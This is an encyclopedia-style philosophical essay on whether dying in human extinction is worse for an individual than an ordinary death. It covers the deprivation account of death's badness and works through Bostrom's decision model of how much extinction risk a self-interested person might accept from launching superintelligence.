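# Whether human extinction is worse for a self-interested individual than ordinary death

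## What exactly is being compared?

Human extinction is the permanent disappearance of the human species. Philosophers who write about it mostly ask how bad it would be for the world or how wrong it would be to cause it. A narrower question is whether dying in human extinction is worse for a person than dying an ordinary death. Some people say yes because the end of humanity is so much larger than the end of one life, while others say no because nobody can lose more than her own life. "Worse than an ordinary death" has at least three readings, and a person can sensibly say yes to one and no to another.

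### Three comparisons

Take a woman of 40, in good health, who will die of some ordinary illness at 82 if nothing happens to her first.

In the same-age comparison, she dies at 40 in both cases, and only what happens to everyone else differs. In the first case, she dies in her sleep tonight of an undetected heart condition, and the world carries on. In the second, something kills every human being tonight, including her, just as painlessly. Saying she "dies alone" in the first case means only that other people survive her.

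The lost-years comparison is between a person dying at 40 along with everyone else and the same person dying at 82 in the ordinary way. The two cases differ in both how long she lives and what happens to other people.

In the aftermath comparison, she lives to 82 in both cases, but humanity either continues for a very long time after her death or ends within weeks of it.

| Comparison | Better-looking outcome | Worse-looking outcome | What differs |
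|---|---|---|---|
| Same age | Dies at 40, others survive | Dies at 40 with everyone | The fate of other people |
| Lost years | Dies at 82, others survive | Dies at 40 with everyone | 42 years of her life, and the fate of other people |
| Aftermath | Dies at 82, humanity continues | Dies at 82, humanity ends soon after | What follows her death, and her last decades too if she knows what is coming |

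Most slips happen with the lost years. Dying in an extinction at 40 is obviously worse for her than dying at 82, provided those 42 years would have been good ones. But a car crash at 40 would cost her the same 42 years, so this tells us nothing about extinction in particular. It helps to split the loss in two:

loss from dying at 40 with everyone instead of at 82 = value of her life from 40 to 82 + extra loss

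Any early death involves the first term, the loss of the remaining years. The extra loss is how much worse it is for her to die with everyone than to die alone at the same moment, which is what the same-age comparison isolates. If the extra loss is zero, extinction tonight is as bad for her as losing 42 years. If it equals a quarter of the life she had left, extinction is as bad for her as losing 52.5 years, counting each year as equally good. The dispute about self-interest and extinction is largely about the size of the extra loss.

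Each comparison comes from a different literature, which partly explains why people mix them up. Philosophers of death have long asked how death can be bad for someone who no longer exists to suffer from it. A common answer, the deprivation account, is that death is bad for a person to the extent that it takes away good life she would otherwise have had. That formula does not include other people, so the two deaths at 40 look equally bad.

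The lost years matter most in a recent argument about artificial intelligence. The argument concerns extinction gambles, which offer people now alive a chance of much longer or better lives at some risk of killing everyone. An earlier essay, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, put the risk that could be rational for humanity as a whole at perhaps a few percent, and remarked that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even riskier gambles. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people in all areas.) In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) likens the choice to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and weighs an average of 40 remaining years against about 1,400 if the operation succeeds. Such an argument uses the lost years to measure what a person stakes. It also depends on an answer, usually unstated, about the two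 deaths at 40, because it measures how bad universal death is by the years each person would lose and adds nothing for the fact that everyone dies.

The main objection starts from what happens after the individual's death. In his Berkeley lectures, *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) asked his audience to imagine living a normal span while knowing that an asteroid would destroy the Earth thirty days after their own deaths. He predicted that few people would be indifferent. Because the asteroid would not shorten their own lives, their dismay could not be about losing years of their own. Scheffler acknowledged that the case also contains a distraction, since friends and relatives still alive at the impact would die violently and early, and horror at this is strong enough that it can hide any other reaction.

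So the two sides can easily end up arguing about different things. A defender of the gamble says that extinction tonight would take 42 years from the woman of 40, as an ordinary death tonight would. A critic replies that humanity's end would trouble her even if she lived all 42. Both could be right. The critic's point counts against the gamble only if the reasons humanity's end is bad for a woman who dies at 82 also apply to a woman who dies in the extinction itself, and some of them may not. Much of Scheffler's case depends on people living for decades with the knowledge that humanity will end, and someone who dies in her sleep on the night of a sudden extinction has no such decades. But if humanity's end is bad for her because it undoes something she worked for, it can undo that as thoroughly tonight as in 42 years.

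### What counts as self-interest

The comparison concerns what is bad *for the individual*. Philosophers call how good a life is for the person living it her well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* connects this to self-interest, which it describes as what is in a person's own interest and not that of others. PhilPapers' *Well-Being* treats "good for you", "in your self-interest" and having "prudential value for you" as equivalent. A self-regarding, or prudential, reason is therefore one based on how well one's own life goes. Well-being differs from other kinds of value, such as moral value. Giving money to a development charity may be morally good, and good for the people it helps, but it is still an open question whether it makes the giver better off.

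A self-interested individual, in this sense, is someone who asks which outcome makes her own life go better and sets her other reasons aside while she asks. She need not be cold or greedy, and she may love her children more than herself.

Love makes the question harder to keep separate, though. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, my well-being can depend on yours without consisting in yours, so Aristotle's description of a friend as "another self" need not mean that a friend's good is literally part of one's own. If the woman's sister falls ill, the woman worries, loses sleep and perhaps loses a companion, and her own life goes worse. If the two of them die in the same instant, she never worries or grieves. Her sister's death is still terrible for her sister. Whether it is also a loss to the woman depends on what well-being is, and not only on her love for her sister.

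The standard division of such theories into three, as *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* records, comes from Derek Parfit's book *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

Hedonists hold that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham measured pleasures by how long they last and how intense they are; John Stuart Mill added that some are better in kind. For any hedonist, an event that never affects a person's experience cannot make her life better or worse. The two painless deaths at 40 are therefore equally bad for her. In the aftermath case, humanity's end after her death does her no harm if she never suspected it, but if she learns at 40 what is coming, 42 years of lower spirits could make her life much worse.

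The classic objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life (writing a great novel, say) without your knowing that they were false. Nozick thought plugging in would be a big mistake. If it would be a mistake in terms of the person's own good, then something besides experience affects her well-being, and humanity's survival might be part of it. Scheffler noted a similarity to his own case, since people who are not indifferent to the asteroid evidently care about something other than their own experiences. A hedonist can grant that and still deny that everything a person cares about affects her well-being. Hedonists can also answer that people who value things for their own sake tend to get more pleasure than people who chase pleasure directly, so we should expect people to be averse to the machine even if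 hedonism is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the matter as a stand-off and warns against dismissing hedonism after a quick look at the thought experiment.

According to desire theories, a person's life goes well to the extent that what she wants actually happens. As *The Elements of Well-Being* puts the view, it makes no difference whether she knows. This theory most readily implies a difference between the two deaths at 40. Suppose she wants her daughter to grow old, or wants people to read her novel in the next century. Both desires have a fair chance of being fulfilled if only she dies, but extinction defeats them, whether or not she has a moment to realise it.

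How much that harms her depends on the version of the theory. The simplest version counts only her present desires, and it has trouble with the case of a furious teenager who, for an instant, wants to shoot himself to spite his mother. Other versions count desires over a whole life, give priority to desires about the shape of that life, or count only what a person would want if she knew the facts. Wanting to be a good mother is clearly a desire about her own life, but wanting there to be human beings in the year 3000 is less clearly one. A theorist who counts only desires of the first kind will find a much smaller extra loss than one who counts everything she wants.

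Objective list theories hold that certain things are good for people, and that their goodness does not reduce to pleasure or the satisfaction of desire. Knowledge and friendship are the usual examples, and some philosophers add autonomy. Perfectionists explain such a list by saying that its items develop human nature, while on hybrid views an item counts only when the person also enjoys it or wants it. How extinction compares with ordinary death depends on what is on the list. Someone who dies at 40 has had the same friendships whether she dies in an extinction or of a heart attack. But if the list includes making a lasting contribution to something, extinction may deprive her of a good that a heart attack would not. Whether such a contribution belongs on the list can be settled only by considered judgement, so people who agree that there is *some* list may still disagree about extinction.

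### Bad for her, bad for the world

An event can be the worst in history and still be no worse for a given victim than an ordinary death would have been, so this comparison doesn't determine how bad extinction is in general.

The philosopher Émile Torres sorts views on the general question by first distinguishing *going* extinct, which is a process, from *being* extinct, the condition that follows. Nearly everyone agrees that extinction would be bad at least to the extent that the process makes people suffer or cuts their lives short. People who hold what Torres calls equivalence views think nothing else about extinction is bad. In their view, a catastrophe that killed eight billion people would be horrendous because of the suffering and the deaths, and the absence of human beings afterwards would not make it worse. If everyone freely chose not to have children and the species died out over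 120 years, they think nothing bad need have happened.

On further-loss views, the absence of humanity also counts as a loss. Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the lesser war, because only the total war removes the whole future. Carl Sagan estimated that 500 trillion people might live in that future, assuming humanity lasts another ten million years. Others with further-loss views point to unfinished work in science, or to art that nobody would be left to see. Pro-extinctionists, by contrast, think a world without people would be better than one with them, usually because of the suffering that life contains. Almost all of them still condemn killing as a means to extinction.

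These positions concern how good or bad extinction is, and views about right and wrong can parallel them. Contractualists hold that an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject, so they may find nothing wrong with a voluntary, gradual extinction that harms no one alive.

An equivalence view is independent of the claim that our 40-year-old loses no more by dying with everyone than by dying alone, though the two look very similar. Someone can think the loss of 500 trillion future lives is an immeasurable moral disaster and still judge that dying in it would be no worse for her than dying in a car crash. Conversely, Torres, who broadly accepts an equivalence view, stresses that going extinct might bring kinds of suffering that other catastrophes do not, since people who know that it really is the end of the world can no longer console each other by saying that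 it isn't. On this view, extinction is bad only because of what it does to its victims, but it is still worse for each of them than an ordinary death.

Bostrom works from a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. This is a moral view because it weighs the interests of everybody now alive, while self-interest weighs only one person's. People easily mistake it for self-interest because it leaves out future generations, but the two can lead to different conclusions about the same gamble. Odds that suit a man of 80 may be poor for a child of ten, and whether they suit either person doesn't settle whether anybody may impose the gamble on both.

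## How much does a person lose by dying in an extinction?

The simplest answer is that the woman of 40 loses 42 years of life. This answer comes from the deprivation account, and it depends on which life one thinks she would otherwise have had and on whether lost life is all that makes a death bad.

### Measuring the loss

In *Death* (1970), Thomas Nagel argued that if death is an evil at all, it must be because of the life it takes away, since being dead has no features of its own to object to. On his view, the time a person spends dead adds nothing to the loss. He pointed out that hardly anyone would care whether they died now or fell into a coma now and died twenty years later without waking. Few would call it a misfortune to spend three hundred years frozen if they got the rest of their conscious life afterwards. And it would be odd to say that Shakespeare has suffered more death than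 Proust because he has been dead for three centuries longer.

Later philosophers turned this thought into a subtraction. Bergström (2014) sets out a version that Fred Feldman published in 1991. Take a possible world, meaning one complete way things could have gone. Its value for a person is everything that is good for her in it minus everything that is bad for her in it. Then:

badness of her death = value for her of the world where she does not die then − value for her of the actual world

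In the hedonist form that Ekendahl (2012) discusses, a death is bad for someone if it leaves her with a smaller balance of pleasure over pain than she would otherwise have had. In *The Badness of Death and the Goodness of Life*, Broome equates the harm that death does you with the good that living on would have done you. The woman's first 40 years are the same whether she dies at 40 or lives to 82, so her loss is the value of the years from 40 to 82.

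According to McMahan, in *Death, Killing, and War*, analytic philosophers broadly accept some account of this type. Garcia and Braun list Nagel, Feldman, Ben Bradley and Shelly Kagan among its defenders.

To apply the formula to the two deaths at 40, let A be the value for her of living to 82 among other people, B the value of dying at 40 while others survive, and C the value of dying at 40 along with everyone else.

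loss in an ordinary death at 40 = A − B

loss in an extinction at 40 = A − C

extra loss from extinction = (A − C) − (A − B) = B − C

A has dropped out of the comparison, so the 42 years, however good they would have been, cannot make one death worse for her than the other. B and C contain the same experiences, so for a hedonist the difference is zero. Anyone who thinks the difference is greater than zero must name something that is good for her in B, is missing from C, and is never experienced by her. The formula allows for such a thing because it leaves open what is good for a person. The deprivation account therefore doesn't prove, without a theory of well-being, that extinction is no worse for her than a heart attack.

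### Epicurus's objection

The Greek philosopher Epicurus would have said that a person loses nothing by dying, whether in an extinction or an ordinary death. She has not died while she exists, and afterwards nobody is left to suffer a misfortune. In *Death and the Value of Life* (1988), McMahan identifies the premise this argument depends on, that a person can suffer a misfortune only if she exists when it occurs. He distinguishes it from another claim often credited to Epicurus, that nothing is bad for a person unless she experiences it as bad.

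Nagel attacked the claim about experience first. If it were true, a man whose friends betray him and laugh at him behind his back would suffer no misfortune if he never found out. Nagel also imagined an intelligent adult whose brain injury leaves him with the mind of a contented infant. The man doesn't mind his condition, but we still think something terrible has happened to him, because we compare him with the person he was and could still have been. Nagel concluded that a person's good and bad fortune depends on his history and possibilities, and that something can be a misfortune even if we can't say when it happens to him.

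McMahan argues against the premise about existence with the case of a man on holiday on a remote island. On Friday his life's work collapses at home. The news would reach him on Monday, but a shark kills him on Sunday. Suppose we agree that the collapse was a misfortune for him although he never heard of it. It is then hard to accept the premise's implication that the collapse would have been no misfortune at all if it had happened a few hours after his death.

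A third difficulty comes from the Roman poet Lucretius, who noticed that nobody is troubled by the eternity before their birth and thought that the eternity after death should trouble us no more than that. Nagel replied that the two are different. If the woman had not died at 40, she would have been alive at 50. But she could not have been born ten years earlier, since a child born then would have been someone else.

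These replies won't persuade a committed Epicurean. McMahan admits, in effect, that his argument rests on a conviction. Most people are surer that death can be bad for the person who dies than of any general rule about when misfortunes can occur, so he gives up the rule. For those who want to keep it, he argues that living on can be good for a person even if dying isn't bad for her, so we can still regret a death because it prevents something that would have been good.

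This dispute makes little difference to the comparison between extinction and ordinary death. If Epicurus is right, neither death harms the woman. On McMahan's fallback, both prevent the same 42 good years. The dispute matters mainly for someone who gives up the rule about existence and also thinks that things can be bad for us without affecting our experience, because those two views together leave open the possibility that events after death can harm us.

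### The young and the old

The number of other victims does not change the woman's loss. If an asteroid kills her and eight billion others, she loses her 42 years and each of the others loses the years they had left. No single person suffers the enormous total of those losses.

Age does matter. A man of 80 who would otherwise have lived to 88 loses eight years in the same catastrophe, and perhaps fewer good years if his health was failing. A student of 20 with the woman's life expectancy loses 62. The abstract of *The Severity of Death* gives the ordinary view that death may well be bad for someone of 80, but is likely to be worse at 40 and worse still at 20.

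The claim that extinction is "no worse than dying of old age" is roughly right for the man of 80, who could expect only a few more years anyway, but false for the student and the woman of 40. For them, extinction is only no worse than any other death at their age, which would itself be a disaster.

Extinction harms a person by bringing their death forward, so the fact that everybody dies eventually does not support the stronger claim. Nagel compared Keats, who died at 25, with Tolstoy, who died at 82. Both will be dead forever, but Keats still lost many years that Tolstoy had.

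Nagel questioned whether Tolstoy's loss was small. From the inside, he thought, a person's life seems to have an open-ended future, and on that view death always takes away an indefinite amount of possible good, whether at 82 or at 806. But if we measured every death against an endless life, the student and the man of 80 would both lose without limit, and it would be hard to explain why we think dying at 20 is worse. McMahan therefore measures a death against what would in fact have happened without it. By this measure, the man of 80 loses about eight years of life, whatever long and happy or wretched futures we can imagine for him.

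That baseline can change if a person gains the prospect of a longer life. McMahan describes two old friends, Faust and Fred, whose lives have been about equally long and equally good. Faust drinks an elixir that gives him the body of an 18-year-old, and immediately afterwards a bus kills both men. The accident is worse for Faust, because he had a second youth ahead of him, though McMahan thinks the two are equally unfortunate overall, since Fred never got the elixir. In the same way, if doctors had been about to give the man of 80 another fifty years, he would lose far more than eight years by dying, whether in an extinction or in an ordinary accident that morning.

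### Which life would she have had instead?

All this assumes that the woman would have lived to 82 among other people had she not died. But "had she not died" can mean several things, and in an extinction, how much she loses depends greatly on which meaning we use.

McMahan illustrates the problem with the case of Mort, who dies of cancer at 30, with a haemorrhage as the immediate cause. Without the haemorrhage, Mort would have lived a few more days in agony, so his death today seems to spare him suffering. Without the cancer, he would have had decades ahead of him, so dying now seems a terrible loss.

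The same thing happens on a larger scale if a catastrophe kills everyone. Suppose the woman dies under a falling roof on the night an asteroid ends humanity. The numbers in the second row are invented for illustration.

| What we imagine away | What she would then have had | What she loses by dying |
|---|---|---|
| The asteroid | 42 good years among other people | 42 years |
| Only her own exposure to it | 5 years alone on Earth, each worth a fifth of an ordinary year to her | The equivalent of 1 ordinary year |
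| Only the falling roof | 10 minutes, until the fire reaches her | 10 minutes |

The lone survivor in the middle row follows from the formula. If the catastrophe had missed only her, she would have had no family, friends or doctors. Most of what makes her years good depends on other people, and so do the food and medicine that would keep her alive. Her remaining life could easily be short and worth little. If it were worse than no life at all, the subtraction would give a negative number, and dying with everybody else would be good for her. An extinction would then be better for her than a car crash that cost her 42 years in a flourishing world.

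That result shouldn't reassure anyone, because it depends on holding the deaths of eight billion people fixed and asking only about hers. One reason not to do this comes from McMahan's discussion of overdetermined deaths, in which another cause would soon have killed the person if the first had failed.

McMahan compares two people who would have died soon anyway. A bus kills Joe, aged 29, who had an undetected disease that would have killed him within two months. In the charge of the Light Brigade, a soldier called Ivan shoots a young cavalry officer whom another soldier, Boris, would otherwise have shot seconds later. It seems right to say that Joe lost only two months of life, but absurd to say that the officer lost only a few seconds. McMahan's explanation is that Ivan and Boris belong to a single causal sequence, the battle and the war behind it, whereas the bus had nothing to do with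 Joe's disease. He proposes that to judge how bad a death was overall, we should imagine that the whole chain of causes leading to it never happened, keep the laws of nature as they are, and see how the person would have fared. The officer would have had a long life without the war, but Joe would still have had his disease without the bus.

A victim of extinction is usually in the officer's position. In the woman's case, the roof, the fire and the deaths of everyone who might have helped her all result from the same asteroid. If we imagine away that whole chain of causes, she has her 42 years among other people. McMahan's proposal therefore supports the top row of the table.

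McMahan's proposal has some trouble with catastrophes that people cause. He defines the causal chain to include the causes of the causes, however far back they go. The causes of a nuclear war that kills everyone plausibly include the Second World War, without which most people now alive would never have been born. The proposal would then compare the woman's death with a world in which she never existed. McMahan meets a similar puzzle with Genette, who dies of an incurable genetic condition without which she would have been somebody else. One answer he considers is to imagine that she has the condition but its effects are suppressed. The equivalent here would be to keep the history and imagine that nobody fired the weapons, which again gives the woman her 42 years. He calls the proposal a tentative sketch, and it relies on a distinction between causes and background conditions that he doesn't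 try to analyse.

The lower rows of the table are legitimate too, since McMahan allows that narrower comparisons can be the right ones for making decisions. Mort's doctors can stop the haemorrhage but can't cure the cancer, so they should think about what those last few days would be like. Likewise, a self-interested woman deciding whether to buy a place in a one-person bunker should look at the middle row, because the bunker would save only her. If she is deciding whether to support a mission to deflect the asteroid, she should look at the top row. On the invented numbers, the mission is worth 42 times as much to her as the bunker, even if she gives no weight to other people's interests. A bunker for ten thousand people would fall in between, depending on what kind of life they could make.

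Joe's case matters too, because some dangers are independent. If a lethal pandemic was already coming and would have killed everyone a month after the asteroid, the asteroid deprived the woman of only one month of life. By the same reasoning, if she dies of a heart condition tonight and the asteroid is due next week, her ordinary death deprives her of a week. McMahan would add that she has still suffered a terrible misfortune in losing her future, though neither cause alone accounts for it. To compare the two deaths at 40 fairly, then, we have to suppose that in both cases the world would otherwise have gone on.

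When a person's future is uncertain, McMahan suggests weighting each good they might have had by its probability. If the woman would have faced a 1% chance of extinction in each later year, her expected loss falls from 42 years to about 34. This reduction is the same whether she dies alone or with everyone else, so the comparison between the two deaths does not change.

### Does an ordinary death involve missing out?

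However, an ordinary death may involve a loss that extinction does not. A person who dies an ordinary death misses events that go on without her, such as her friends' dinners and her daughter's wedding. In an extinction, those events never take place, so she does not miss them.

Missing these things is a large part of what is bad about dying. *Kamm on the disvalue of death* traces all of death's badness to the loss of future life. It counts seeing one's grandchildren grow up among the goods a person loses, along with the effects she could have had on others. But the dinners and the wedding are already part of what makes the woman's 42 years good, so adding a separate loss for missing them would count them twice. Extinction also takes them from her, because without the asteroid the dinners would have taken place and she would have been there.

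A lone survivor of a catastrophe that killed everyone else would have little left to live for. This doesn't show that she lost little when the catastrophe happened, because the catastrophe also took away what she would have lived for. The thought that people who die in an extinction have "nothing to miss" is appealing because of cases like hers.

Even after this correction, ordinary death may be worse in one way, because the person is left out while others carry on. A patient who knows she is dying may feel this keenly, and a hedonist will count her unhappiness, but someone who dies in her sleep has no such feeling. On a desire theory, someone who badly wants her rival not to outlive her gets her wish in an extinction and not in a car crash, so for her the extra loss from extinction could be slightly below zero. But versions of the theory that count only desires about one's own life may well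 exclude that wish, and she might not keep it if she thought about it calmly, so it seems a weak basis for calling extinction the better death.

### Is lost life all that matters?

Some philosophers think the deprivation account is incomplete. In a chapter of *Almost Over*, Frances Kamm considers why death is bad for the person who dies, and ends by applying her views to whether we should lament human extinction (see Cholbi's 2022 review). Kamm accepts that deprivation can make a death bad, but she adds three other factors.

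Kamm calls the first "Willhavehadism", the idea that a death is worse the less good life the person will have had by the time it comes. In her example, with names added by the review of *Almost Over* in *Mind* (2024), Tom dies at 20 and loses five good years, while Filippa dies at 50 and loses twenty. The deprivation account implies that Filippa's death is worse for her than Tom's is for him, but Kamm judges the opposite. She also thinks that if we could save only one of them, it should be Tom, because he is worse off. The *Mind* reviewer replies that this depends on how much more life each would gain. If rescue would give Tom one extra day and Filippa twenty years, any reasonable priority for the worse off would favour Filippa. The reviewer concludes that Kamm's idea complements the deprivation account and doesn't replace it.

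The reviewer also points out that the two ideas differ only when we compare different people. For any one person, they always give the same measure of how much better it is to live on than to die now. If an extinction killed both Tom and Filippa, Kamm's idea might change our view of which of them fared worse. But it would give neither of them a reason to think that dying in the extinction was worse than dying alone on the same night, since Tom, for example, would have had 20 years in either case if he had lived.

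"Alloverism" is Kamm's name for the idea that death is bad simply because it ends a person's existence and conscious experience. Someone moved by this idea might prefer a long coma followed by a final year of life to living that year now, just to delay the end. But the woman who dies at 40 stops existing whether she dies an ordinary death or in an extinction. Extinction also ends humanity, which may be a reason to regret it, but it is hard to see how that makes her own end any more final.

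The remaining factors are the insults that death involves. In Belshaw's list, death happens to a person and destroys her, takes away a life she already had, brings her down from a good state to at best a neutral one, and ends all hope of a good future. Kamm uses these insults to explain why a life cut short seems worse than a life that started late. They all apply equally to death from a heart attack and death in an extinction caused by an asteroid, at least if the future in question is the person's own.

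McMahan's additions to the deprivation account can make dying in an extinction worse for the woman than dying alone. He gives more weight to lost goods that would have had closer psychological links to the person who died. He also thinks that a death is worse if it frustrates what she wanted and makes her past efforts pointless, especially if she had made sacrifices for the future. Suppose that she has practised the cello for twenty years in the hope of one day playing well. Either death at 40 ends that hope. But if she has spent those years building up a school, her colleagues can keep it open after she dies alone, so much of what she worked for still happens, whereas none of it does if everyone dies. A hedonist will say that this makes no difference to her, since she never finds out. If it does make a difference, and the waste is as bad for her as losing five good years of life, then she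 loses the equivalent of 47 years by dying with everyone, compared with 42 by dying alone.

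## What is the selfish case for risking extinction?

If dying with everyone is no worse for the woman of 40 than dying alone, then from her own point of view a risk of extinction is like any other risk of early death. People accept such risks when they drive to work or agree to an operation. How large a risk she should accept depends on what she gains if things go well. In his working paper, Bostrom considers a very large benefit: superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might cure all diseases and reverse ageing.

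### Risky surgery

Bostrom compares developing AI to risky heart surgery. He rejects the comparison to Russian roulette that critics sometimes make, because someone who declines to play is safe, and nobody alive today is safe. His patient has advanced coronary artery disease and, without a bypass operation, can expect to live several more months, with a small but growing chance of a fatal heart attack each day. The operation carries a much higher risk of immediate death, but if it works the patient gains many years in better health.

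About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone else now alive will die within decades. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares claim in a recent book that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom answers that one could equally say that everyone dies if nobody builds it. That is true of the people alive now, but other people would replace them, so his answer works only on his person-affecting view. His simplest model gives every existing person the same prospects, so a person with average prospects gets the same result whether she asks what is best for everyone alive or only for herself.

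The model compares remaining life expectancy with and without superintelligence. For life without it, Bostrom subtracts the median age, a little over 30, from world life expectancy at birth, about 73 years, and rounds the result to 40 years. For life with it, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. Dividing 1 by 0.0007 gives an average of roughly 1,400 years. Lifespans would vary widely around that average, with half of all people dying within about 970 years and more than a third living past 1,400. He calls the estimate conservative because superintelligence might also prevent many of the accidents and infections that kill 20-year-olds now.

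Now let x be the probability that launching superintelligence immediately kills everyone. Someone who launches has a 1 − x chance of 1,400 more years, and someone who never launches has 40. The two are equal when

(1 − x) × 1,400 = 40

x = 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97.1%

Launching raises life expectancy if the risk of extinction is below 97.1%. At exactly 97.1%, a person has a 1-in-35 chance of living another 1,400 years on average and otherwise dies at once, which gives the same 40 expected years as not launching.

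Bostrom also gives a more general version. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch and m₁ the rate after a successful one, and let q₀ and q₁ be how good a year of life is before and after. Launching raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀)

On his numbers, m₀ is 1/40 and m₁ is 1/1,400. If life after the launch is no better than before, the limit is 97.1% again. It rises to 98.6% if each year is twice as good, and to 99.7% if each year is ten times as good.

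### How the answer varies from person to person

The formula becomes simpler if we combine length and quality into a single payoff ratio, k. This is the value of a person's remaining life if the gamble succeeds, divided by its value if she refuses. Count her life if she refuses as 1. Success is then worth k to her, and death is worth 0 (or less than 0, if dying with everyone involves an extra loss). Accepting is worth (1 − x) × k, so she is indifferent when

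break-even risk = 1 − 1/k

For 1,400 years against 40, k is 35, but most of the rise in break-even risk comes at much lower values of k. A gamble that doubles the value of her remaining life has a break-even risk of 50%, and one that multiplies it by ten has a break-even risk of 90%. Going from 35 to 70 adds less than two percentage points. Someone who doubts that anyone will ever live for 1,400 years can therefore still arrive at a very high break-even risk.

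Assuming a smaller benefit makes a bigger difference. Bostrom also considers a case where superintelligence adds only 20 years, so that people with 40 years left would have 60. Then k is 1.5 and the break-even risk is 33.3%. If those 60 years are twice as good as present ones, the break-even risk is 66.7%.

Many people also differ greatly from the average person's 40 years. The table applies the formula to the 20-year-old student, the 40-year-old woman and the 80-year-old man, and assumes that their quality of life does not change.

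| Person | Years left if they refuse | Break-even risk if success brings 1,400 years | Break-even risk if success adds 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student of 20 | 62 | 95.6% | 24.4% |
| Woman of 40 | 42 | 97.0% | 32.3% |
| Man of 80 | 8 | 99.4% | 71.4% |

With the larger prize, all three would accept almost any risk. With the smaller one, the man of 80 would accept nearly three times as much risk as the student, because 20 more years would more than triple the life he has left but would add only about a third to hers. Bostrom notes that people who are poor, ill or miserable, like the old, have less to lose and more to gain, so their self-interest favours an earlier launch.

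### Why not wait?

These calculations compare launching superintelligence now with never launching it, and leave out the option of launching later. A patient facing a dangerous operation would consider waiting if surgeons were getting better every year. The risk of superintelligence may also fall as researchers learn to make it safe. Launching now could therefore be much better than never launching and still be a mistake, because waiting would be better.

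Suppose the risk is 50% now but will be 5% in ten years. Launching now gives the average person 700 expected years. If she waits, she has about a 78% chance of surviving the ten years and then a 95% chance of a successful launch. Waiting therefore gives her about 1,045 expected years, including those she lives before the launch. She should wait, even though 50% is far below her break-even risk.

Bostrom turns this into a rule. Suppose that safety work reduces the risk by the same proportion every year, at a continuous rate r. Waiting exposes a person to the ordinary death rate m₀, but it also makes the eventual launch safer. Expected life is longest if the launch happens when

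risk = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year (so that 50% becomes 45% after one year), r is about 0.105 and the rule gives 18.6%. At that level, another year of work would reduce the risk by about two percentage points, which no longer makes up for the 2.5% chance of dying in the meantime. Getting from 50% to 18.6% takes 9.4 years.

The table gives some of the optimal delays Bostrom reports. The last column assumes that people discount future years by 3% a year.

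| Risk if launched now | Share of remaining risk removed each year | Best delay, no discounting | Best delay, 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | Launch at once | Never launch |
| 50% | 1% | Launch at once | 29 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 1% | 14.3 years | 75.8 years |
| 80% | 10% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years |

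Without discounting, most of the delays are short. If safety work goes very fast, people don't need to wait long, and if it goes very slowly, they gain little by waiting. The longest delays come when the risk starts high and falls slowly. (For a starting risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year, the paper's table repeats the 14.3 years that belongs to 80%. The paper's own formula gives about 31.)

Bostrom's more detailed models divide the wait into two stages, before and after the system is built. He expects safety work to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system, so a delay at that stage improves safety more than an equal delay earlier. His phrase "swift to harbor, slow to berth" summarizes the best plan in many of these scenarios, which is to build the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full release.

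The option to wait also makes young and old disagree again. When the choice was now or never and the prize was 1,400 years, the student and the man of 80 gave nearly the same answer. If the launch risk instead starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, a man with eight years left should want a launch today, because the rule favors launching at any risk below about 54%. The student already has the death rate that Bostrom uses for life after a successful launch, which is that of healthy 20-year-olds. If she waited ten years, she would have roughly a 1% chance of dying, and the launch risk would fall from 50% to about 17%. The model gives everybody a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, which implies a 22% chance of dying in those ten years. The published delays are therefore probably too short for young people.

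They may also be too short if people can live longer by other means. If the woman of 40 could expect medicine to keep her alive for another 200 years without superintelligence, her payoff ratio would fall from about 33 to 7 and her break-even risk to 86%. More importantly, waiting would be less dangerous for her. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment, expected within five years, that cuts the rate of age-related decline by 90%. Waiting 50 years would then be no more dangerous than waiting less than ten years is today. He models the effect of lower death rates but doesn't estimate how likely they are, though he says that new medicines need long trials and are unlikely to have a large effect quickly. His main tables therefore suit someone who expects no such breakthrough in her lifetime.

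### Counting later years for less

The 3% discount rate matters more than its effect on the delays suggests. It represents pure time preference, which means caring less about something simply because it will happen later. The model counts the chance of dying first separately. At 3%, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a year today.

Discounting greatly changes the choice between launching now and never launching. The value of a life with a constant death rate m becomes 1/(m + 0.03), so a life expectancy of 40 years is worth about 18 present years, and one of 1,400 years only about 33. The payoff ratio drops from 35 to 1.8, and the break-even risk from 97% to 44%. The table therefore lists "never launch" for a risk that stays at 50%. If life after the launch is twice as good, the break-even risk rises to 72%.

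The 97% figure therefore applies to someone who cares as much about the year 3000 as about next year, provided she is alive to see it. Bostrom treats discounting the future as a preference some decision-makers have, without arguing that they should. Someone who thinks all parts of her life matter equally has no reason to discount, but for someone who cares less about distant centuries, most of the potential gain disappears.

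People may also be cautious about gambling with their lives and refuse, for example, a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. If we assume the degree of caution that Bostrom takes from health economics and don't discount future years, 1,400 years of life is worth about 14 times as much as 40, so the break-even risk is still 93%.

### Longer lives or richer ones

Economists have studied a similar choice and often reached more cautious conclusions. In Chad Jones's 2024 article *The A.I. Dilemma*, as Bostrom summarises it, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries the same risk of extinction every year. The planner is a utilitarian who adds up everyone's well-being, not a selfish individual, but a typical person faces the same trade between a higher income and a chance of dying. Jones found that the best running time depends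 heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer.

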